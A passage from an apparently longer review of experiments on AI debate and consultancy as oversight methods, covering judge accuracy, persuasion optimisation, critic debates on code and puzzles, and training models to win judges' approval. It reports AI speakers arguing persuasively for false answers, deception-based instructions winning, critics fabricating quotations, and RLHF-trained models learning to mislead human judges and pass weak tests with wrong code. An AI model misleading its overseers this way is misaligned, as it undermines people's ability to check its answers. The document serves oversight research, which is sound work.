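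These figures somewhat overstate the judges' ability, because many of the solutions were correct. On one set of school mathematics problems, a judge that accepted every solution would have been right about 89% of the time. The solutions also came from models that were answering the questions, not trying to persuade a judge.

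## Debates where the judge lacks the evidence

A judge who hears only one speaker cannot compare that speaker's evidence with anyone else's. In the best-known debate experiments, researchers add a second speaker but hide the source material from the judge. They use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The speakers have read the text and the judge has read little or none of it, so the speakers know more than the judge even if they reason no better.

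### Short debates

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about a story. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with up to three extracts from the story. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question and could look at the whole story. For some questions they saw only the story, for others also the extracts, and for the rest the arguments as well.

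The workers were most accurate when they saw the extracts without the arguments, and least accurate when they saw only the story. The extracts chosen by the two sides helped them, but the arguments about those extracts did not, possibly because the two writers never responded to each other.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up, therefore added rebuttals. It used the 16 most accurate of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. They answered 74.8% of questions correctly with only the story and the extracts, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. These differences were not statistically significant. When the researchers changed the payments so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the share of wrong answers was about 13% with or without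 arguments.

Annotators rated the arguments for right answers as better than those for wrong ones, but the arguments didn't help the judges. The judges may have relied on the story instead, since they could skim it.

### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues hid the story from judges, who saw only what the speakers quoted but could ask questions and prolong the debate. Most of the speakers were undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, and the researchers estimated that someone who had read all of it would score about 92.5%.

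In 52% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage. Most debate mistakes had other causes. In 46% of them, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, and in 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other.

When GPT-4 argued in place of the students, judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy, not a significant difference. GPT-4 was a weaker debater than the students, so more skilled speakers seemed to make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. The evidence for this is weak, because the differences between human and AI speakers were not significant either, and the participants had changed during the months of data collection.

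### Making debaters more persuasive

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this pattern with language models as the speakers, varying how persuasive they were. The debates had three rounds, and both formats had the same total word limit. The table shows judges' accuracy with the most persuasive speakers.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
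|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |

The team measured persuasiveness without using the answer key. Two debaters argued over the same questions, then swapped sides and argued again, so that neither benefited from having the easier answers. The share of debates a debater won was its win rate. From the win rates of 20 debaters the team calculated Elo ratings, a system first developed for chess. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win with probability

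1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

The strongest version of GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141, and a version of the older GPT-3.5 had −60. A gap of about 200 points means the stronger debater should win 76% of the time.

To make a debater more persuasive, the team had it write several versions of each argument, sometimes 16 or more, and kept the one chosen by a second model, usually GPT-4-Turbo. The second model had not read the story. It saw each version next to a dummy reply that only said the opponent was wrong, and estimated how likely it would be to choose the debater's answer. This method selects for arguments that convince the judge, whether or not they are true. Other debaters revised their arguments after criticism, which raised their ratings less.

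The team used the answer key only afterwards, to give each debater one rating for arguing for right answers and another for arguing for wrong ones. The first rating minus the second is the debater's truth advantage, measured in Elo points. When two copies of the same model debate, their general skill cancels out, so only this difference affects the result. A difference of about 200 points would make the judge right 76% of the time.

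Debaters with higher overall ratings had a larger truth advantage. On a separate set of questions, the judge was also more accurate when two copies of a more persuasive model debated each other. But in consultancy, accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose, because selection helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones.

Khan and colleagues suggest that the result in consultancy comes from the models' earlier training on human feedback, which had already made them argue well for right answers and badly for wrong ones. Selection then had more room to improve the arguments for wrong answers. In debate, the speaker with the right answer could still quote passages that its opponent had left out.

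### Weaker and stronger judges

The team also had several models judge the same debates. GPT-4-Turbo was more accurate than Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 at every level of debater skill. In consultancy, more capable judges did hardly any better than less capable ones, because they were better at using evidence from both sides but little better at noticing what a single speaker had left out.

The stronger judge also did better in longer debates. GPT-4-Turbo remained accurate through six rounds, while GPT-3.5 became clearly less accurate after two. Taking the majority of several GPT-4-Turbo verdicts raised accuracy by four percentage points in debate and slightly lowered it in consultancy. Combining the verdicts of six people, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy in debate to as much as 98%.

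People were more accurate than the model judges in every format, and they had some idea of when they were right. In one debate format, people were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. Accuracy also varied among human judges. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the better half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time.

These results support the gradual version of the assumption, but only when the debater has an opponent. They do not show a level of competence at which false arguments stop misleading judges. Judge models also differ in weaknesses other than poor reasoning, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reasoning ability. GPT-3.5, for instance, was the judge most likely to change its verdict when the two answers swapped places.

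People and models may not find the same arguments persuasive. Human judges were less accurate when the debaters were Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5 than when they were GPT-4-Turbo, as expected from model judges' ratings of the debaters. But human judges were about equally accurate with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, even though model judges had rated those two 139 points apart.

### Training by self-play

Choosing among 16 arguments is a mild form of optimisation, because it leaves the model unchanged. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, instead trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on debates against itself. At each turn the model wrote two speeches, and the researchers continued the debate from both. Without using the correct answers, they then trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the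 side it argued for.

The trained debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time, and the judge became four percentage points more accurate. The gain in accuracy is clear but small compared with the gain in persuasiveness, so most of what the debater learned probably helped it argue for either answer, right or wrong. A consultant trained in a similar way convinced the judge in about 50% of cases, up from 36%, but the judge's accuracy showed no trend.

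Persuasiveness therefore did not reduce accuracy in consultancy this time, possibly because the judge was different. Arnesen and colleagues point out that Khan's model judge agreed with its strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. When half of the consultants argue for wrong answers, such a judge can be right at most 60% of the time, even if it accepts every right answer. Arnesen's team had trained its judge on human verdicts to make it less agreeable. Part of the earlier decline may thus have happened because the judge agreed too readily, rather than because the consultants lied better.

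The team also used two new versions of consultancy to find out which part of a debate helps the judge.

| Format | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, neither replying to the other | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides together, with replies | 77% |

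Most of the nine-point improvement came from hearing both sides. Replies could account for at most two points, and one-turn debates, which allowed no replies, produced verdicts as accurate as two-turn debates. This result fits poorly with the original case for debate, which relies on debaters refuting lies. It fits better with the economic models, in which a rival helps the judge mainly by disclosing what the first speaker withheld. But these debaters were small models that may not have been good at refutation.

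After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story, while the consultant quoted fewer and mostly repeated itself. GPT-4o then judged the speeches as a second judge. Debaters that did well with the first judge also did well with GPT-4o (correlation 0.98), but the link was much weaker for consultants (0.51). Some of what the consultants learned evidently exploited the judge used in training.

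### Verified quotations

In all the experiments that hid the story, the judge could recognise genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues used a program that compared each quotation with the text, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and marked exact matches as verified. They told the judge to trust only verified quotations. Kenton and colleagues used the same system in their debates about hidden articles. Under this system the speakers, like Milgrom's salesman, can conceal facts but not forge them.

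Khan and colleagues let speakers use only quotations, only arguments, or both. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, so arguments helped the side with the wrong answer more than quotations did. Parrish and colleagues had found that people also did best with extracts and no arguments. When Khan's team surveyed its human judges, 81% of those who replied said they relied mostly on quotations.

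Without quote verification, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was correct, and a judge who had not read the original could not tell. Models do invent quotations. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic trained on mathematical problems routinely made up quotes instead of criticising the mathematics.

Verifying a quotation shows that the words are in the text, but not that they support the claim. In one of Parrish and colleagues' examples, an alien ship tells its human passengers that its masters will be displeased if the humans arrive damaged. One writer quoted this line to argue, correctly, that the ship's main concern was to deliver the passengers unharmed to its masters. The other quoted it to suggest that the masters were bounty hunters, who do not appear in the story. The quotation would pass the check in both cases, and the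 judge would still have to decide which reading was justified.

### An advantage that comes from the speaker

In these experiments right answers were usually easier to defend, but this may be because of who was defending them. Developers train language models to be honest, and any judge will seem more discerning when a model argues badly for falsehoods. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies, judges rejected 87% of GPT-4's wrong answers and accepted 74% of its right ones. With human consultants they rejected only 60% of the wrong answers and, judging by the overall average, accepted about 88% of the right ones. Judges seemed better at telling right answers from wrong with GPT-4 (*d′* about 1.8) than with people (about 1.4), largely because GPT-4 argued badly for the wrong ones.

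Khan and colleagues found that models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. If a model always conceded, the judge would be right every time, and the researchers would learn nothing about the judge. The team reduced the problem by choosing wrong answers that had some support in the story. On other sets of questions, models still conceded however the team worded the instructions.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, separated a speaker's beliefs from the truth by using questions with no correct answer, mainly moral dilemmas. They asked four models for their views several times in different words, and kept the 145 questions that each model answered consistently. The models then debated both sides, with another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. All four were more persuasive when defending their own view, in both debate and consultancy.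 On factual questions, a capable model's beliefs are mostly right, so this effect would look like an advantage for the truth, but it would favour the false answer when the model was mistaken.

However, the models may not have argued worse for views they rejected. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing the models' beliefs, it tended to prefer the ones that went against those beliefs, finding them clearer and more relevant. The judge may instead have shared the debaters' opinions. When both sides wrote at the same time, the judge gave the same verdict on a question 84.5% of the time on average, whoever was arguing.

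Two results are hard to explain by the speaker's honesty alone. Debate beat consultancy in Michael's study even though the student debaters had practice arguing for assigned positions. In Khan's study, selecting the most persuasive arguments reduced the honest speaker's advantage in consultancy but increased it in debate. If that advantage came only from clumsy lying, it should have shrunk in debate too.

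A longer search might still find more persuasive lies. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, repeatedly rewrote debaters' instructions and kept those that won most often. In one test with ten questions, more persuasive instructions also led to more accurate verdicts (correlation 0.89). But in a 20-round run, instructions based on deception overtook those based on rational argument in the last two rounds.

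### Missing evidence and missing ability

Khan and colleagues used only questions that all readers with unlimited time answered correctly but fewer than half of hurried readers did. A judge who saw the right passages would therefore probably understand them. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, the debater was a much less capable model than the judge, and its only advantage was having read the story. These experiments show that two opposing debaters can pick out the few passages a judge needs from a long text, and that better judges make more use of those passages.

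These results do not show that debate can make up for a judge's lack of skill. When Khan's team had Claude 2 judge debates between stronger GPT-4 models on exam questions, with no text hidden from the judge, the debates did not make Claude 2 more accurate. Even in the team's debates about stories, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the human judges' mistakes.

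## Debates where the judge lacks skill or starts from a wrong belief

If the judge can see everything the speakers can see, an opponent can't reveal text the judge hasn't seen. It can still help by pointing out a mistake the judge would have missed, provided the judge then recognises it as a mistake. Even a judge with the necessary skill and evidence may start out believing the wrong answer or be influenced by how a speaker presents a case.

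In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments with language models, judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every type of task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side. Judges were also more accurate with debate than alone when the debaters could quote an article the judge had not seen, but results were mixed in mathematics, coding and logic. Carro and colleagues note that accuracy in these tests could fall when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

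### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues investigated when debate helps. In their debates, a proposer and a critic argue for two rounds about the proposer's solution, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, the proposer defends the same solution alone. The tasks were 976 programming problems, graded by hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. In these puzzles, the solver must work out from a few examples how to transform a grid, and the answer counts only if every cell is right.

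Most of the solutions were right, so accuracy would flatter a judge that accepts nearly everything. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1 instead. For each verdict ("correct" or "wrong"), let *T* be the number of solutions that rightly received it, *A* the number that wrongly received it, and *M* the number that should have received it but did not. Then

F1 = 2*T* / (2*T* + *A* + *M*)

and macro-F1 is the average for the two verdicts. If 70% of the solutions are right, a judge that accepts them all is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 41%.

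The next table shows the five pairings of debaters and judge. The critic's lead is its macro-F1 minus the macro-F1 of a judge who sees only the solution. The leads and acceptance rates are approximate because they are calculated from published error rates.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Critic's lead (points) | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Wrong solutions accepted after consultancy | Wrong solutions accepted after debate |
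|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +20 | +14.0 | 61% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +16 | +14.0 | 49% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +12 | +15.7 | 70% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | +1 | −0.2 | 38% | 43% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | −6 | +1.4 | 42% | 42% |

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Those judges still accepted at least 95% of the right solutions, so they had not simply become stricter. For the larger Qwen models, *d′* rose from about 1.4 to 2.1. In the other two pairings, the experiment could have missed a gain of up to three to five points, but it would have detected a gain as large as those in the first three.

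Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge. Being better at checking solutions than at producing them was not enough, since this was true of all the debater models, including those in the two pairings where debate failed.

The critic also limited how much debate could achieve. Gemini's critic failed to object to 22% of the wrong solutions, and its judge accepted the same share after debate. In all three successful pairings, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's.

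### Checking and testimony

A judge can check a critic's objection for itself or weigh it as testimony. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read transcripts of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself, such as by tracing a program on an example. In the three successful pairings, the judges did so 88% to 100% of the time in both debate and consultancy. In the other two, they checked less often when a critic was present, with the rate falling from 82% to 31% for gpt-oss-20B and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B. No person verified these labels, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact rates.

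One program was supposed to build a tree in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a requested total. The smallest possible total for *n* nodes is 2*n* − 1, but the program rejected only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample inputs and approved the program. After the critic explained the lower limit, the judge tested three nodes with a requested total of 3, a case neither speaker had mentioned, and the program returned a tree with a total of 5.

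In one failed case, a critic correctly warned that a program gave the wrong answer for an input of 0, where it printed 4 instead of 1. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrongly claimed that the code treated 0 as a special case and printed 1, and it accepted the program with 99% confidence.

These results do not show that checking caused the successes. In both failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge and the judge checked less, so either could explain the failure. In the successful pairings, a judge that copied the critic would have scored about as well. Checking would matter more with a critic that had learned to win by raising false objections, but these critics mostly erred by approving wrong solutions. They wrongly rejected at most 2% of the puzzle solutions and 3% to 11% of the code.

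### A more competent judge

Elasky and colleagues gave the same code debates to a stronger judge so that only the judge's competence varied. They also tried simpler instructions that no longer told the judge to distrust the proposer or work through its own test. The table shows macro-F1.

| Judge | Instructions | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Sceptical | 69.2% | 83.3% |
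| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Sceptical | 80.5% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0% | 83.9% |

The stronger judge did much better than the weaker one in consultancy but hardly any better in debate, where the weaker judge was already close to the critic's own score of about 86%. The benefit of debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 under the sceptical instructions, and to an unclear 1.9 under the simpler ones. The more competent judge therefore needed the critic less, but did not surpass the critic's own accuracy.

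Telling the judge to be sceptical sometimes made it find faults that did not exist. In one debate, both speakers correctly said that a program worked, but the judge overruled them, citing an error that the preceding line of code prevented. However, the simpler instructions made gpt-oss-20B less accurate, partly because it produced more verdicts that the researchers' software could not read.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairings, debates that ended there produced the same verdict as full debates 94% to 99% of the time. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic, with each consultant solving the problem and defending its own solution, produced no clear gain with the larger Qwen judge and a loss of 5.6 points with the smaller one. Arnesen and colleagues had found that hearing a second speaker helped even when the speakers didn't reply to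 each other, but their second speaker argued for the opposite answer.

Faults in an answer key can make debate look worse than it is. In earlier experiments by the same team on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of wrong solutions after debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The team blamed errors in the benchmark, and a later review flagged problems in 57% of its 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last day. A series from 1 to 10 January should therefore have ten dates, but the test required nine. A judge persuaded by a sound argument for ten would have been recorded as accepting a wrong solution.

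The critic's lead is a promising explanation, but five pairings are too few to establish it as a rule. The debaters in the successful pairings were also among the most capable, so some other aspect of capability may explain the difference.

### When one speaker is stronger

Elasky's proposer and critic were the same model. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied debates where the honest side is weaker. The overseer argues for the right answer, a stronger system argues for a wrong one, and a judge decides.

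They used Elo ratings to measure each model's general capability and its skill in the game. Skill in the game is flat for models too weak to play well, then rises linearly with general capability, and levels off once further capability no longer helps. On the rising part, the gap in game skill between two models is proportional to the gap in their general capability. By the usual Elo formula, an overseer rated 200 points below the stronger system in the game has a 24% chance of winning a single contest, and one rated 400 points below has a 9% chance. The overseer's chance stops falling once the stronger system's skill in the game levels off.

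Engels and colleagues also studied chains of oversight, in which each trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one that then supervises the next. They estimated that such a chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in the debate game for a total gap of 400 points in general capability. Elasky and colleagues note that success declines as the overseen system gets stronger. A competent judge therefore does not make debate safe if the honest speaker falls far enough behind.

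### Beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. Both groups judged specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The speakers were copies of GPT-4o with access to both reliable sources and misinformation, and judges could question them over three rounds.

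| Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate beat consultancy by 10 points overall, but its lead among sceptics was not statistically significant. Sceptics started out about as accurate as the other group, so their outlook did not make them much worse at judging these particular claims. The experiment therefore provides less evidence about correcting wrong beliefs than its division into two groups might suggest.

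Truth had some advantage even in consultancy. Judges changed their minds in 75% of sessions when they started with a wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, and in 51% when they started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. If we treat a change of mind as accepting the consultant's answer, *d′* is about 0.65. Mainstream judges were easier to mislead than sceptics. When the consultant argued against a right answer they already held, they abandoned it in 61% of sessions, compared with 39% for sceptics.

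Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy.

However, the researchers did not assign people to the two formats at random. All 68 took part in consultancy first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for debate because they had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. By then, these 51 had also practiced the task. Their initial answers were only slightly more accurate, but they may have been better at using arguments.

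Model judges also did better with debate. After debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%, so the stronger judge again had no advantage. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 78.5% when it role-played the human participants, using their backgrounds and beliefs, and the debaters knew those details. On climate claims, which only models judged, consultants arguing for wrong answers again greatly reduced accuracy, while accuracy after debate was steadier.

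### Unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people have weaker opinions, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it had funded research into them and concluded that they were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements, each with three turns of up to 100 words.

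Of the 507 participants, 92 chose between the statements before and after reading a debate on the same question. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people talked with a consultant. Their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after), but the consultant raised their confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

| | Initially wrong, then corrected | Initially right, then misled |
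|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate corrected many more people than it misled, while consultancy corrected and misled about equal numbers. But the debate group happened to start below 50%, and its final accuracy was not clearly better than guessing or than the consultancy group's. Participants in two other conditions also answered the same question before and after a debate. Among all 324 people, including the original 92, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which is stronger evidence of a real but modest benefit.

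Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among participants who started with a false general belief, such as that no one had ever built a working supersonic aircraft. Among those who started with the right general belief, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. The first group had more room to improve, and most of that group still ended up with the wrong answer.

### Models that know the answer and models told to disbelieve it

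The same debates had mixed effects on model judges. In one test, the judges answered the question before and after the debate. In another, the researchers told half the judges to hold a true belief about the general subject and the other half to hold a false one.

| Judge | No assigned belief: before | After | Assigned belief: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 52.5% | 53.8% |
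| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 50.3% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 52.3% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 51.5% | 52.5% |

Only three of these changes were statistically significant: GPT-5.2 improved without an assigned belief, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved with one. The debate lowered the accuracy of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B from 72.3% to 47.5% when it had no assigned belief.

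Among judges with assigned beliefs, debate sometimes pushed each group further towards the belief it already had. GPT-5.2 judges with a false belief dropped from 16.7% to 5.6%, while those with a true one improved. But the models had instructions both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons. A model that kept the false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to see which side was right.

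Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the capability gap between judge and debaters is moderate. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability to learn from them, and Gemma too weak to follow them. But Carro and colleagues did not vary the gap separately, and their suggestion doesn't explain why human judges benefited, since they presumably had the largest gap of all.

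### Panels of judges

In theory, a panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues grouped the answers of 216 people into 72 panels of three who had read the same debate. A majority vote was right in 43.1% of panels before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The unweighted result after debate is about what independent errors would produce, since three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time reach a correct majority 63% of the time.

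Discussion did not improve people's accuracy further. In groups that chatted for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. This added confidence may make a group harder to correct later.

The researchers also formed panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4. They gave most judges on each panel one general belief and the rest the opposite belief, then let the judges discuss the debate. In panels of three, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. The next table separates minorities that were right from those that were wrong.

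| Panel | Right minority judges who gave up their answer | Wrong minority judges who adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of identical models, judges in a correct minority switched to the majority's answer more often than those in a wrong minority, even though they had been more confident. This could mean that the wrong arguments were more persuasive, or that the judges with a false belief followed their instructions more rigidly. In mixed panels, judges in a wrong minority switched more often, although the difference between mixed and identical panels was statistically clear only with seven judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%.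 Their members also had different personas, so the mix of models may not explain the gain.

Requiring three identical judges to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because panels that began with a correct majority abandoned it during discussion. Going from three judges to seven brought no clear improvement under any voting or discussion rule.

### Presentation

The speakers in these experiments could choose their own style. Liu and colleagues instead varied the style themselves in debates about four detective stories. They gave one side extra length, technical-sounding language, logical fallacies or an argument anchored to its opening facts, and left the other side unchanged. Each of the 369 participants read one debate without having read the story, then chose between the culprit and an innocent suspect, earning a bonus for a correct answer.

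These devices moved verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (margin of error 2.9 to 14.2). The estimated effects of individual types ranged from 7 to 11 points, but the study was too small to establish any of them separately.

The average combines different results for the two speakers. Judges chose the first speaker's suspect in 71% of the plain debates, 67% when the first speaker used a device, and 50% when the second speaker did. The devices therefore seem to have helped only the second speaker, though the plain debates had just 72 judges.

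Participants were right only about 52% of the time overall, so the debates barely helped them find the culprit. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a preference for the first speaker. But that side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the gap could also have come from some stories being harder than others.

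None of the usual signs of a good judge was a good predictor of accuracy. People who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Experience of judging or taking part in debates made no clear difference, and those most familiar with detective stories did worse than those least familiar (42% versus 58%). Knowing about a particular bias did not protect people from it.

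Participants who correctly identified the side using a device chose that side less often (48% versus 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit. Distrusting a speaker's style helps only if that speaker is wrong, and in this experiment the speaker using the device accused the real culprit half the time.

Attention to physical evidence was more promising. In the story of a stolen necklace, 29 of the 34 people who based their explanation on physical clues were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who did not. The important clue was the marks pointed heels had left in the carpet. Many of the others blamed a colonel because his large pockets could have hidden the necklace. In another story, people who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest, so advice to look for it would not always help.

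### Why the results differ

Elasky's judges had everything they needed to test a solution, but often did not know where to look for a fault. A critic could point to an input on which the program failed, and a competent judge could then confirm the failure. This is how debate is supposed to help in theory, and confirming a fault takes less skill than finding it alone.

Carro's human judges lacked knowledge that a debater could supply. For example, a debater could tell them that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, had entered commercial service in 1976, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such aircraft never worked. Most of the larger models already had this knowledge, so debate could help them less. Liu's participants could not read the story being debated. They had only the facts that two debaters selected from it, and they could not ask for more. With so little to check, they had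 more reason to rely on how the debaters presented their cases.

The size of the capability gap matters less than it appears, because a judge can gain little from debate and still be accurate. When Elasky and colleagues used a stronger judge, the gain almost disappeared but accuracy stayed high. Debate also didn't help when gpt-oss-20B was the judge, even though the debaters were a much larger model. The critic was no better than the judge at this task.

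The choice of material and judges biased the results in different directions. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the side using the device and moved none away. They also chose the innocent suspects whom earlier readers had suspected most. A typical debate would probably contain fewer effective devices and a less tempting wrong answer. Rahman and colleagues selected their debate judges for careful reasoning, which probably favoured debate. Carro and colleagues wrote their false statements to be as plausible as the true ones, but had no specialists check either set.

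These choices may also explain the conflicting results on confidence. In Carro's experiments, people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. Confidence can indicate accuracy like this if some judges recognise a decisive fact and others know they have not. In Liu's experiment, the selected facts made the innocent suspect look guilty to many people, and those who found the case convincing had no reason to feel unsure.

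A determined speaker might still have a larger effect than the 8.6 points Liu found. The researchers wrote the instructions for each device in advance, did not tailor the arguments to individual listeners, and tested them only on models before showing them to people. None of the speakers in these experiments had learned from a judge's verdicts which arguments worked.

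## Models trained to convince a judge

Most of the speakers so far did not learn from the judge's verdicts. A model in training does, and over thousands of attempts it can discover errors that ordinary arguments would rarely expose. In a common training method, the model writes several answers to the same question and the judge scores them. The model then becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored above average. Several of the studies below use a version called GRPO, which adjusts the model in proportion to

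*A* = (*r* − average score in the group) / (standard deviation of scores in the group)

where *r* is the answer's score. If the judge accepts one answer in a group of eight, *A* is about 2.5 for that answer. If it accepts six, *A* is only about 0.5 for each of them.

A wrong answer that fools the judge gets the same score as a right one. On problems the model cannot yet solve, such an answer may be the only kind that scores, and training then reinforces it strongly. Training also tries many more answers than Khan and colleagues' experiments did, where debaters chose among 16 or so drafts. Even a short run of 150 steps with 64 answers per step produces 9,600.

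### Human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model for approval makes it better at misleading people. One model answered two-choice questions about the QuALITY texts and argued for its answers. Another wrote programs for APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each.

People are too slow to score every answer during training, so the researchers used automatic substitutes. For the reading questions, they rewarded one version of the model using a predictor of the verdicts people gave in Khan and colleagues' experiments, and another using a predictor of the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked each program with only 2.4 simple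 tests on average.

People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per reading question and could consult the text. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers had dropped candidates who did badly or were careless in a practice round, and they paid more for correct verdicts.

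| Task and training reward | Rise in answers approved (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Incorrect verdicts before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, predicted verdicts | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, predicted preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

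In all three cases, judges approved more answers after training, but hardly more of the answers were correct. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in its accuracy cannot explain why they rose. In the first row, the judges did worse than chance on the trained model's answers.

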